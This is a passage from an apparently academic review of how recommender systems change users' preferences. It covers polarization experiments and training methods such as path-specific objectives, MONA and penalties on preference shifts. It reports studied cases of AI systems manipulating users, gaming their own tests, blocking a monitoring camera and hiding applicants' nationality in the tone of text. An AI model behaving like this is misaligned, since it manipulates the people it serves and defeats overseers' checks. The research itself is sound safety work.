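Kasirzadeh and Evans built the hardening effect into their simulation, and the recommender learned to use it. They say that their model greatly simplifies polarization, and they base the effect on research that includes *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (Bail, Argyle and colleagues, 2018). In late 2017, Bail and colleagues surveyed 1,652 Americans who identified as Democrats or Republicans and used Twitter at least three times a week. They offered a random subset 11 dollars to follow an automated account for a month. The account retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators and organizations on the opposing political side.

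Republicans in the group that received the offer became more conservative by 0.12 points on a seven-point scale of policy opinions, or about 0.11 standard deviations. Among the 53 who could answer every question about the tweets, the estimated effect was 0.60 points. Democrats became more liberal by 0.02 points, statistically indistinguishable from no change. The study therefore supports the hardening in the simulation for one side but not the other. It also measured opinions, whereas the simulation models clicks. The simulated users change much faster, too. In the calculation above, seven articles nearly double a user's probability of clicking, while the account in the study sent out about 700 messages over the month.

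Bail and colleagues warn against concluding that opposing views polarize people in all settings. They paid people to follow the accounts, could not identify what caused the effect, and used messages from political elites, who are more polarized than most voters. Other evidence points the opposite way. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* describes a two-month field experiment on Facebook in which news from outlets on the other side reduced affective polarization, or hostility toward people of the opposing party.

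During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta on much larger experiments that altered people's feeds. The academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment closest to the simulation's premise. For three months, the researchers reduced how much 23,377 Facebook users saw from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning. The share of posts from such sources fell from 53.7 to 36.2 percent, and the share from sources on the other side rose from 20.7 to 27.9 percent.

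If opposing content substantially hardened people's views, the treatment should have made them more extreme. It had no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including affective polarization and ideological extremity. Nyhan and colleagues rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more in either direction. That bound doesn't exclude an effect as large as the 0.11 among Bail's Republicans, but seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 of zero. These results call for some caution because the treatment was mostly not political. Only about 7 percent of what the median Facebook user saw concerned politics, and much of the like-minded content was replaced by content from sources with no clear leaning.

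One result of this experiment still resembles the simulation. People saw fewer posts from like-minded sources, but their rate of comments and reshares per such post viewed rose by 0.13 standard deviations. Attitudes had not changed, so a plausible explanation is that these posts had become scarcer, or that only the most appealing ones still reached people. A system that maximizes clicks could learn to use such an effect without changing anyone's opinions, and no one could tell from the click record whether it had changed them.

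Another of the Meta experiments, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess et al., 2023), replaced the algorithmic feed with one that shows the newest posts first. The sample was about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users (Princeton SPIA, 2023). People given the new feed spent much less time on the platforms, but their polarization and political attitudes did not detectably change. Removing reshared posts did not change attitudes either, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*.

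These null results come from taking something away from people who had already used the platforms, often for years. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, also studied the effect of turning the algorithm on. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active users of X, formerly Twitter, to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Among the roughly one quarter who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved an overall index of political attitudes 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95 percent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). The shift appeared in policy priorities and in views of the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. Among people who already used the algorithmic feed, turning it off changed the index by only 0.02 standard deviations,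 indistinguishable from zero. Neither switch affected affective polarization or party identification.

Part of the explanation may be that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they could keep following after it was turned off. If so, an experiment that only turns a feed off can find no effect even though the feed had changed people earlier. But the algorithmic feed was the default, so the people already using the chronological feed had deliberately chosen it, and they may also have reacted differently for reasons the survey did not measure.

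This evidence supports the claim that recommendations can change opinions, but it contradicts the simulation's rule for how opinions change. X's algorithm showed people more conservative posts, and they moved toward those posts, not away from them. The change appeared mainly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved. A recommender that had learned to use this effect would polarize conservatives by showing them more of their own side, and would not need to lose engagement by showing unpopular articles for a while. The shift could be a side effect of promoting posts that people already found engaging, so it doesn't show that X's algorithm had learned to change opinions because this raised engagement.

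*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that changed the political content people saw on X and did find an effect on affective polarization. In the summer of 2024, after three days with unaltered feeds, a browser extension reordered the feeds of 1,256 participants for a week so that they saw more or fewer posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. People who saw fewer of these posts became 2.11 degrees warmer toward the other party on a 100-degree scale (confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and people who saw more became 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues estimate that shifts of this size equal roughly three years of change in American public opinion, though the intervals are wide and nearly reach zero. Here too, the posts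 that made people colder mostly agreed with their own politics, since the extension added hostile posts from the participant's side.

A recommender gains from such changes only if its recommendations change people's opinions and those opinions change what people click. Piccardi and colleagues found that changing the number of hostile posts in people's feeds had no significant effect on how often they visited X, how long they stayed, or how often they liked and reshared posts. People shown more hostile posts liked 5.46 percent of what they saw, compared with 4.48 percent in their control group, and people shown fewer liked 4.15 percent, compared with 4.96 percent in theirs. Both differences are in the direction that would reward polarization, but either could be due to chance. The groups also differed both in how they felt and in which posts they saw, so the comparison doesn't separate the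 two effects. To isolate the effect that the simulated recommender exploited, an experiment would have to vary what people see at first, then show everyone the same posts and count the clicks.

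## Training a system to ignore its effect on preferences

A recommender can get clicks directly, by showing posts people like, or indirectly, by changing what people like. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a way to reward the system during training for only the direct effect. The trained system can still change people's preferences, but training doesn't reward it for the clicks it gains that way.

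In the earlier example, the political feed gets clicks on 60 percent of its posts and the nonpolitical feed on 50 percent, so ordinary training favors the political feed. The political feed would get only 40 percent if it did not make users partisan. A path-specific objective instead counts the clicks each feed would get if users had the opinions that some default feed would have given them. If the default is the nonpolitical feed, the nonpolitical feed wins by 50 percent to 40. If the default is the political feed, the objective treats users as partisan whatever the system does, and the political feed wins by 60 percent to 50. The system then polarizes its users even though it has no incentive to change their opinions. The method therefore needs a default that the designers have reason to trust.

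### Delicate variables

Farquhar and colleagues split the state into an ordinary part, S, and a part they call delicate, which here is the preference state θ. A variable is delicate if it is hard to say which of its values deserve reward and if deliberate attempts to change it can easily do harm. Political beliefs are an example. There may be no defensible way to rank them, and even if there were, people might not trust a recommender's designers to write the ranking down. Some delicate variables are not preferences, such as a market price that the law forbids a trader to manipulate.

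In the causal influence diagram, an action can reach later rewards by several routes:

A₁ → S₂ → R₁ (kept)

A₁ → θ₂ → S₃ → R₂ (cut at the first arrow)

A₁ → S₂ → θ₃ → S₄ → R₃ (cut at the second arrow)

The cuts exist only in the model that computes the score, so real recommendations still change readers' preferences. The arrows out of θ remain, so the system can still adapt to what people want.

Let a be the action under evaluation, ā the default action and π the policy that the agent expects to follow afterwards. The path-specific objective gives a the score

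E[U(a, θ_ā)],

which is the expected total reward if the agent takes a and then follows π, while θ takes the values it would have had after ā. In the cut diagram, no path leads from the action to θ, so the objective creates no instrumental control incentive on θ.

To train on this score, designers first forecast θ under the default. They then simulate the agent's action and its consequences using the forecast instead of the real θ, add up the reward, and adjust the policy. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three kinds of forecast. The most principled one simulates how preferences would develop under a trusted policy. Where this is impossible, designers can assume a rule for how preferences normally change, or hold them at their present value. Everitt and colleagues hold them fixed when they propose rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions.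 The forecast must not depend, even indirectly, on the action under evaluation, because forecasting θ under the agent's actual behavior would turn the method into ordinary reinforcement learning.

Experiments on real users generally cannot measure this score when effects extend over more than one step. A click today can affect tomorrow's clicks directly, which should count, and can also affect the user's later opinions, which should not. Computing the score requires giving today's click its actual value for the first effect and its default value for the second, but no experiment can set one variable to two values at once. Designers therefore need a simulator or strong assumptions about how people change, as well as some way to observe θ.

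### What the agent does with changes it did not seek

In a small example from the paper, an agent wants ice cream before it melts. A long path is worth 1 and a short path is worth 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push that person into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. A path-specific agent that treats the person's position as fixed expects nothing from the short path, so it takes the long one.

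Suppose the agent has a 10 percent chance of acting at random at each step. It sometimes pushes the person by accident, then deliberately takes the short path because the way is clear. Its average reward rises to 1.43. Farquhar and colleagues consider this behavior desirable in many cases, because the agent responds to the actual state of the world. With 11 points subtracted for each push, the fallible agent averages 0.9, while the ordinary agent gets −1.

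The same flexibility works less well for Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Only Bob's preferences change in this model, so a path-specific objective ignores every later effect of an action and ranks actions by how Bob scores them now. Natural Bob wants to be left alone, so the system never converts him. But if a friend converts him, he wants more conspiracy theories, and the system supplies them at every step. He would recover if the system stopped, but the objective gives no weight to that, so the system keeps him a conspiracy theorist even though it has no incentive to.

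### Short-sighted learners that shift their users

A simpler way to make a system ignore its influence is to reward it only for the next step. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) reports that this can fail even when the learning algorithm itself is entirely short-sighted. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's inputs caused by its own behavior. A recommender can cause this shift by changing its users' interests or by changing which people keep using it. Either change can make clicks easier to predict.

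Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behavior present if the behavior would improve performance, and hidden if the learner would not pick up the behavior even with unlimited capacity and training. A one-step horizon hides the incentive to shift users but leaves it present, so another part of the training process may reveal it.

To find out when this happens, they built a very simple test, in which a learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

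| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds half a point now and subtracts a full point in the next round. Constant cooperation therefore averages 0 points per round, and constant defection averages −0.5. Cooperating corresponds to a recommender giving up clicks now to make its users more profitable later. A learner that maximizes only the present round's reward should defect, and it passes the test if it does.

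Simple learners with a discount factor of zero passed. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common method that runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst 20 percent with copies of the best 20 percent. Many learners then cooperated, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. Each learner still adjusted its policy only to immediate reward, but learners that had cooperated in the previous round tended to have higher rewards, so the selection step copied them. This happened even with selection after every round, because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the round before.

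Selection is not the only possible cause. Q-learning without a population, and with a discount factor of zero, learned to mostly cooperate in 10 of 30 runs, but only from a specially chosen starting point. Otherwise, it always learned to defect.

Krueger and colleagues tested a remedy called context swapping. They rotate the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that when one learner cooperates, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit. Cooperators then gain little advantage in selection. Swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of simple learners, although cooperation still reached as much as 20 percent with ten learners and selection after every round. None of the Q-learning runs with swapping settled on cooperation.

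### Two remedies in one simulated recommender

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users a topic increases their interest in it, and users who like what they see visit more often. Twenty recommenders learned to predict clicks, with or without a selection step every ten rounds.

With selection, the recommenders became accurate sooner, and their users' interests changed faster and further. Better accuracy could explain part of this, since an accurate recommender keeps showing people the topics they already like. But when Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders of equal accuracy, selection was still associated with larger shifts above 60 percent accuracy, though with smaller shifts below it. This fits their explanation that only fairly capable recommenders can exploit the incentive.

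Context swapping made learning harder here without noticeably reducing the shifts that selection caused. The copies start with the same users, but those users develop differently under different recommenders, so behavior that works in one copy may fail in the next.

Farquhar and colleagues used the same simulation to test path-specific objectives. They changed the score that decides which recommenders get copied, computing it as if users' interests had followed a forecast. They tried three forecasts. The first kept users' interests as they were at the start, the second simulated how they would change under random recommendations, and the third assumed that each user's favorite topic became slightly more popular at every step. They did not treat users' loyalty to the service as delicate, because they thought a recommender may fairly win loyal users by serving them well.

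Over 100 runs, all three versions reduced the drift in users' interests by similar amounts, though the random-recommendation forecast reduced it slightly more. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty changed at about the same rate as before, and training took less than 15 percent longer. Context swapping looked effective at first but eventually led to more drift, because it improved the recommenders' accuracy.

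The objective slowed the drift but did not stop it. Even a recommender that chose at random changed the simulated users' interests somewhat, because users became more interested in whatever they saw. The objective's drawbacks may also be larger on real platforms, because the designers of the simulation knew exactly how users' interests changed, which made the forecasts easy to compute.

### Influence without an incentive

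An agent with no incentive to influence a variable is safe only if the variable is what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to harm it. Their example is a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure but stays shut if someone uses it as a mallet. Similarly, a program that makes users type out a command in full before deleting their work protects them from slips but not from an intruder. Path-specific training suits variables that are safe from accidents but open to deliberate attack.

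People's preferences may not be such a variable. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs are relatively stable, since most people can think critically while others try to pull them in many directions. But they also say that the posts that most interest someone, given their present views, may be the ones that would radicalize them. A recommender with no incentive to radicalize anyone would then still choose those posts for the clicks they get directly. The conservative shift in the experiment on X's feed may be an example of this, and if so, a path-specific objective would not have prevented it.

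Carroll and colleagues take the simulated recommender's remaining drift as evidence that many real settings are unstable, which is one reason they count side effects as influence. They add that scoring by people's undisturbed preferences can itself favor changing those preferences, as when an assistant helps someone achieve an ambition that makes them a different person.

The best reply is that deliberate optimization produces the worst cases. An optimizer that gains from changing people will search for the change that benefits it most, including changes its designers never thought of. Without that gain, it changes people only as a side effect of actions that are worthwhile for other reasons. For example, Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated news recommender polarized users by first showing them unpopular articles from the other side. Under a path-specific objective with a suitable default, showing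 those articles would lose clicks with no offsetting gain, so the recommender would no longer use this strategy. But a recommender that polarized people by showing them more of what they already liked could continue to do so.

The reply is therefore convincing when manipulation would require the system to give up reward, but weak when the most rewarding action is also the harmful one. How much harm falls into each group is an empirical question. Stability is also hard to establish, because a single harmful accident refutes it and a long record without accidents supports it only for the kinds of behavior that occurred.

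Ignoring influence also has an advantage over trying to prevent it. Krueger and colleagues point out that a system with no incentive to change people's preferences differs from one with an incentive to preserve them. The second might obstruct changes people would welcome, such as those prompted by good arguments or new evidence.

### Approval in place of foresight

More recent work applies the same idea to language models without requiring designers to mark variables as delicate. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train an agent to maximize only the reward for its next action, but include in that reward an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. At each step, the agent's policy should choose the action with the highest

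r_I + r_A,

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's approval. Planning ahead then comes from the overseer's judgment, and the agent has no instrumental control incentive on any later state or reward. An assistant trained this way could not gain from soothing Alice's health worries today in order to get higher ratings next month.

In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that were correct but very easy to pass, so its measured reward was high while its code did badly on separate, better tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the code was better. In another experiment, an agent on a grid was supposed to push one box into a hole, after which a camera would end the episode. Agents with longer horizons learned to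 block the camera and push in two boxes, but the MONA agent did not. Both experiments involve tampering with an evaluation over several steps, but neither includes a person whose preferences change.

The method also fails if approval depends on what happens after the action. In a third experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality before a decision. When approval of a rewrite depended on how well a fixed copy of the model then decided the application, the model learned to signal nationality through the rewrite's tone. Similarly, if an overseer approved an assistant's advice because users were later satisfied, the assistant would again have an incentive to change what satisfies them.

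An agent trained with MONA can still gain from one-step influence, by making the overseer think that an action will turn out well. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA does not solve sycophancy, in which a model tells people what they want to hear. The agent also misses good strategies whose value the overseer cannot foresee. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, but proposed it for later ones whose plans people could no longer reliably check.

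Another option is to limit a system's influence. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) analyzes a system that sends a user one message per round and gets more approval for the same answer if the user has come to rely on it. In its main example, influence on a scale from 0 to 1 settles at 1/3 when the system's discount factor is 0.6, at 8/9 when it is 0.9, and at about 0.99 when it is 0.99. A cap on influence limits how much the user can lose per round, but the system still has an incentive to build up reliance if the cap leaves room for it.

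## Penalizing the preference shifts a recommender causes

A designer can also leave in place a recommender's incentive to change people, but penalize the recommender for changing them. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) develops a version of this idea. The designer first forecasts how a planned recommender would change its users' preferences, then trains it on a score that drops when people come to enjoy things that a reference version of themselves would not. Both steps take place before any real user sees the recommender.

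### Users as directions on a circle

The model represents each item of content as a vector x and a user's preferences at step t as a vector u_t. An item's value to the user, which Carroll and colleagues treat as engagement, is the dot product u_t · x. In their experiments, both vectors have two dimensions and length 1, so an item's value is the cosine of the angle between them. An item that points the same way as the user's preferences is worth 1, one at a right angle is worth 0, and one that points the opposite way is worth −1.

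At each step, the recommender shows the user a slate, or mix of items, and the user picks one. The probability of picking item x is proportional to

(share of x in the slate) · exp(β u_t · x).

Users therefore favor items that are common in the slate and close to their preferences. The number β determines how consistently they choose close items. At β = 0 they pick from the slate at random, and at a very high β they nearly always take the closest item.

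In the simulation, β depends on where a user's preferences lie, with one peak of 1 at 80 degrees and another of 4 at 270 degrees. If all kinds of content are equally common, the choice rule gives an average value of about 0.45 per pick at the first peak and 0.86 at the second. A recommender can nearly double a user's engagement by moving them from the first peak to the second, even if it keeps showing the same mix of content. This represents the worry that recommenders gain from making people predictable.

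The simulated users also expect future slates to resemble the current one, especially its most common items, and tend to adopt preferences that those future slates would satisfy. Carroll and colleagues based this rule on an economic theory in which people choose convenient preferences. The users start at around 130 degrees, much closer to the lower peak than to the higher one.

### From past clicks to future preferences

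A real platform records slates and clicks but never observes u_t. Carroll and colleagues therefore train a neural network to predict a probability distribution over a user's preferences at the next step from the user's past slates and clicks. The choice rule uses this distribution and the next slate to predict the probability of each possible click. Training adjusts the network to make these predictions fit users' actual clicks.

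The method depends on the assumed choice rule because, without some assumed link between preferences and clicks, very different preferences could explain the same behavior. Even with the rule, two different distributions over preferences can predict identical clicks, though this caused no problems in the experiments.

To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the designer starts with a real user's history. The new recommender picks a slate, the network and the choice rule simulate a click, and the designer adds the slate and the click to the history and repeats. Averaging over many runs gives a forecast of the user's preferences at any later step. The forecast can be accurate only if the network handles histories unlike those in its training data well, since no one has yet seen how people respond to the new recommender.

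The penalty also requires an estimate of what the same user's preferences would be if they had received different recommendations from the beginning. One network estimates the user's initial preferences from their later clicks, and another predicts how those preferences would change under the alternative recommendations. These estimates were generally somewhat less accurate than the other estimates.

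### Two references and a penalty

Carroll and colleagues name two ways a user's preferences could develop that they somewhat trust, and treat large departures from these as suspect instead of trying to define harmful shifts. In the first, the user keeps their initial preferences, u₀. This is a crude reference point, since people's preferences also change for good reasons.

The second is what they call natural preference shifts. Ideally, these would be the shifts that occur when a user has direct access to all content and can process it all. No one can collect data on such a user, so they substitute one who receives random recommendations, with preferences u_t^rnd. This user serves as their version of the no-action baseline.

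The distance between the preferences that develop under a recommender π and a safe reference is

D(u^π, u^safe) = Σ_t E[x_t · u_t^π − x_t · u_t^safe].

Here x_t is the item the user picks at step t under π. The first product is the item's value to the actual user at that step, and the second is its value to the reference version of the user. If the recommender has led the user to love videos they would otherwise have disliked, the first product is high and the second is low, so the distance grows.

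The penalized objective subtracts both distances from total engagement:

Σ_t E[x_t · u_t^π] − ν₁ D(u^π, u₀) − ν₂ D(u^π, u^rnd),

where ν₁ and ν₂ set the strength of the two penalties. Let V_now be total engagement, and let V_initial and V_natural be the total value of the same items by the two sets of reference preferences. Substituting the definition of D then gives

(1 − ν₁ − ν₂) V_now + ν₁ V_initial + ν₂ V_natural.

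The experiments weight the three totals equally, which means setting ν₁ and ν₂ to one third. Engagement still counts, including any that the recommender gains by changing people, so the penalty reduces the incentive to change them without removing it. A path-specific objective gives no credit for such gains. The penalties can also be too strong. If ν₁ and ν₂ add up to more than 1, engagement has a negative weight in the formula, and the recommender gains when people enjoy their picks less.

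### Results in simulation

Carroll and colleagues generated 10,000 user histories of ten steps each and used 7,500 of them to train the networks. They then trained recommenders that choose among six kinds of slate, each centered on a different type of content. Some maximized only the next step's score and others looked far ahead. In the first experiment, both training and evaluation used the true rules of the simulated users, with these average totals:

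| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One-step, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender moved users' preferences far from where they began and concentrated them in one region of the circle. Users ended up engaging heavily with content that had no overall value by their initial preferences. The one-step recommender had a milder version of the same effect, so shortening the horizon did not prevent it.

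With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender kept users closer to both references, but engagement fell about 30 percent, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this slightly lower, though a company that sells advertising might consider the drop large. The one-step recommender had higher engagement with the penalty than without it, which is possible because the most engaging choice at each step need not produce the most engagement in total, as with clickbait.

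A real designer would not know the users' true rules, so in the second experiment Carroll and colleagues trained the long-horizon recommenders on the learned model of users and then evaluated them with the true rules. The penalty raised the combined score from 3.36 to 15.52 and lowered engagement from 6.40 to 5.48. By the combined score, the penalty still helped despite the errors in the learned model.

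The learned model was less reliable for evaluation. It gave the unpenalized recommender a combined score of 7.17, more than double the true 3.36. It also estimated that users' picks were worth 1.48 by their natural preferences, when the true figure was −1.83. A designer who relied on these estimates would have thought the recommender much less harmful than it was. The model always ranked penalized recommenders above unpenalized ones, where the differences were large. But of the two penalized long-horizon recommenders, it scored the one trained on the learned model higher, though that one was actually slightly worse.

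### How much the scores establish

The combined score is the sum of the same three terms that the penalized recommenders were trained to maximize, so its increase from 6.33 to 16.05 mainly confirms that the training worked. The increase would show that users were better off only if the sum measured their welfare, and Carroll and colleagues claim only that it is a better proxy than any of its terms alone. The ranking also depends on how the terms are weighted. Based on the totals in the table, the unpenalized long-horizon recommender would score higher than the penalized one if engagement counted more than about 5.4 times as much as each of the other terms.

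Unlike a true distance, the distance measure D can also be negative. For the penalized long-horizon recommender, the distance from initial preferences is 5.28 − 6.21 = −0.93, so users valued their picks less than they would have at the start. D compares how much different versions of the user value the items picked, so it does not directly measure how far preferences have moved. Someone's tastes could change a lot without raising D, as long as the feed kept serving what they used to like.

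Several features of the simulation also favor the method. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive to change people. The simulated users have to pick something from every slate, while a real user who dislikes the feed can leave. The histories came from recommenders that chose slates without regard to the user. On a real platform, people see political posts partly because they clicked on political posts before, which makes it much harder to tell whether the feed changed their taste or responded to it.

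The choice rule is another weak point, because people may click on something they regret, or like a video only to get more of the same kind. Carroll and colleagues found that the estimates remained good when the rule was somewhat incorrect, but got worse with larger errors. Errors in the rule also made the network worse at predicting clicks. A designer could notice this, but not if a wrong rule predicted clicks as well as the right one.

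Random recommendations are a doubtful substitute for having no recommender. Even in the simulation, they shift people's preferences, mostly toward the lower peak at 80 degrees. Outside the simulation, people without a recommender would search for things, ask friends or rely on an editor's selection, none of which resembles a random feed.

People may also respond differently to a feed they know to be random. *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025) reports a laboratory study in which cues presenting a song as recommended or not recommended changed how much people liked it, depending on how much they trusted the system. Their trust depended on the system's accuracy and formed within the first ten trials. Users would probably soon stop trusting random recommendations, so a network trained on responses to a trusted recommender could mispredict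 how random recommendations would affect users.

### A cap in place of a penalty

Kanwal and Tran propose to limit influence directly. They represent a person's preferences as a state θ with four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, the commitments that make up the person's identity, and abstract values such as security or benevolence. The layers can conflict, as when someone wants to watch another short video but also wants to finish a course and thinks of themselves as a serious reader. One of their constraints limits how much conflict between the layers builds up while a person uses the system.

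Another constraint, bounded influence, compares the system's policy π with a baseline policy π₀. At each step t, the difference between the two is

Δ(t) = d(E[θ_t | π], E[θ_t | π₀]),

where d is some measure of distance between average preferences. A policy is admissible only if

Σ_t Δ(t) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max for every t.

A penalty allows a larger shift if the gain in engagement is large enough, while a cap rules out any shift over the limit, whatever the gain. The cap therefore has an advantage if engagement turns out to be worth more to the company than the designers expected. But as with the cap on an adviser's influence, the system still gains by shifting preferences up to the limit.

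Kanwal and Tran present δ_max as a limit on the speed of change, but in their formula it limits the distance from the baseline at each moment. If δ_max is 0.5 and the budget B is 5, a system could move someone by the full 0.5 in a single step and use up the budget by keeping them there for ten steps. It would then have to return them to the baseline at once, which is also an abrupt change. A limit on speed would instead restrict how much the distance can grow from one step to the next.

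Both limits would also allow a policy whose shifts cancel out on average. For example, if θ is a position on a political scale, a system that is equally likely to push someone left or right may leave the person's average position unchanged. Carroll and colleagues' measure evaluates the items picked in each history separately, so opposite shifts do not cancel out.

The layers, however, show a weakness in any penalty based on clicks. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their u_t reflects behavior in the moment and does not capture long-term preferences well. It is closest to the layer of short-term wants. A feed could erode someone's commitments without changing their clicks, so the penalty would not detect it. If the person instead began to follow their commitments rather than their urges, their clicks would change, and this could be penalized as an unwanted shift. Kanwal and Tran could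 in principle measure distance in every layer, but they leave open how to represent the layers, which distance to use and how large the limits should be, and they report no experiments.

### When the starting point is the problem

Both references in the penalty start from the person's existing preferences. Suppose a compulsive gambler values betting tips at 0.9 and hiking videos at 0.1, and would keep those preferences under random recommendations. A recommender that keeps serving betting tips scores 0.9 for engagement and 0.9 by each reference, or 2.7 per step. Another recommender gradually gets him interested in hiking until he values hiking videos at 0.9. From then on, it scores 0.9 for engagement but only 0.1 by each reference, or 1.1 per step. The penalty therefore favors keeping him a gambler, even though the two recommenders are equally engaging.

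If the gambler was about to quit on his own, using his initial preferences as the reference would be even worse, because it would reward the recommender for keeping him as he was, which is called preference lock-in. Carroll and colleagues warn that a system relying on initial preferences alone would try to keep preferences static. The natural reference partly corrects for this.

Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when people's existing preferences reflect addiction, discrimination or violence, and that protecting a person's agency may then require changing those preferences. They let the baseline depend on context, so an educational system, for example, might be compared with a human tutor. They do not specify who should choose the baseline.

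One candidate is the user. *What do you want to want?* (2022), a thesis on recommender systems, proposes that people direct their own preference change, because inferring preferences from behavior alone can steer them badly. This would help a gambler who wishes he could stop, since his stated aims conflict with his clicks. It would not help with an employer who prefers applicants from their own ethnic group and sees nothing wrong with that. There, someone else has to make the political decision that the preference should not serve as the standard.

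The feed may also have already shaped users' existing preferences. In the experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, people who switched to the algorithm came to follow different accounts. As a result, even their chronological feeds contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had not switched. Estimating users' initial preferences from later clicks could help in principle, but only for preferences as far back as the start of the platform's records.

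*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) argues that showing a shift to be harmful inevitably involves a value-laden debate, and that equating manipulation with any significant change in preference has serious drawbacks. This favors using the distance measure as an alarm, as Carroll and colleagues also suggest. A person reviewing a flagged recommender can then conclude that it helps gamblers quit. Used as a penalty in training, the same measure discourages the recommender from helping them, and no one reviews the individual cases.

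### Data from real users

Several later studies use data from real people, but none trains a recommender with this penalty. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) discusses two methods that learn preference change from data, one of which is by Carroll and colleagues. The other, which *Causal Disentangled Recommendation Against User Preference Shifts* (2023) applies to records of people's interactions with books, mainly concerns changes with outside causes. It can track a reader's loss of interest in children's books, but it is not designed to determine whether the recommendations caused this.

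*An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (Rystrøm, 2023) examines whether recommendations make it harder for people to change their preferences. It analyzes Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018 using an estimate of this difficulty called Barrier-to-Exit, which rose significantly over the period. But the analysis covers only users whose preferences had changed according to the same measure, and Amazon's catalog and customers also changed greatly over those twenty years. The trend is consistent with the worry that recommenders make people predictable, but does not show that the recommender caused it.

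Learning from platform data is also difficult because a deployed recommender keeps learning from the people it influences. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a randomized experiment on a short-video platform in which a temporary campaign meant to promote social good changed what users did, and the recommender learned from their behavior. Engagement remained higher after the campaign ended. Forecasts that assume a fixed recommender would miss such effects.

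The largest of these experiments tested whether a feed can be changed for its users' benefit without reducing engagement much. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to alter desktop users' Facebook, Reddit and X feeds for six months around the 2024 US election. They assigned 9,386 people to the normal feeds or one of five alternatives. One promoted posts that a classifier rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned, and another added news from credible sources.

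Across the five alternatives, affective polarization fell by about 0.03 standard deviations. Active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. These small changes in use suggest that the 30 percent loss of engagement in the simulation may not occur in real feeds. But Stray and colleagues chose content they expected to reduce hostility and did not penalize shifts in preferences. A penalty for moving people away from their initial preferences could even have counted against these feeds, since making people less hostile is also a shift.

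## Eight answers to which self should judge

The penalty on preference shifts gives equal weight to three judges: the person as they are now, as they were at the start, and as they would have become under random recommendations. Its designers chose both the judges and the weights. Carroll and colleagues focus on this choice in the paper that introduced the dynamic-reward MDP. They compare eight objectives on the same few examples and conclude that each one either encourages influence that people might well object to or is too cautious to be very useful.

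Let r(t, θ) = R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) be the score of step t under preference state θ. Most of the objectives differ only in which θ they use to score each step.

| Objective | What the system maximizes | Why it is appealing | Existing practice it resembles | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ r(t, θ_t) | Whoever lives through a moment should judge it | Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on clicks | Converts Bob if there are at least three steps |
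| Final reward | Σ r(t, θ_H) | People often judge best in hindsight | Training chatbots on ratings of finished answers | Converts Bob even if there is only one step |
| Initial reward | Σ r(t, θ_0) | A system that ignores changes in preferences should have no reason to cause them | Learning a person's reward function once and optimizing it from then on | Pushes a writer into a life he comes to hate |
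| Natural-shift reward | Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ under π_noop) · r(t, θ) | People also change by themselves, and the judge should change with them | Path-specific objectives that forecast undisturbed preferences | Does the same to the writer |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ r(t, θ_t), using only policies that keep preferences on the no-action baseline | It rules out influence and then satisfies people as they are | None | Cannot help anyone change |
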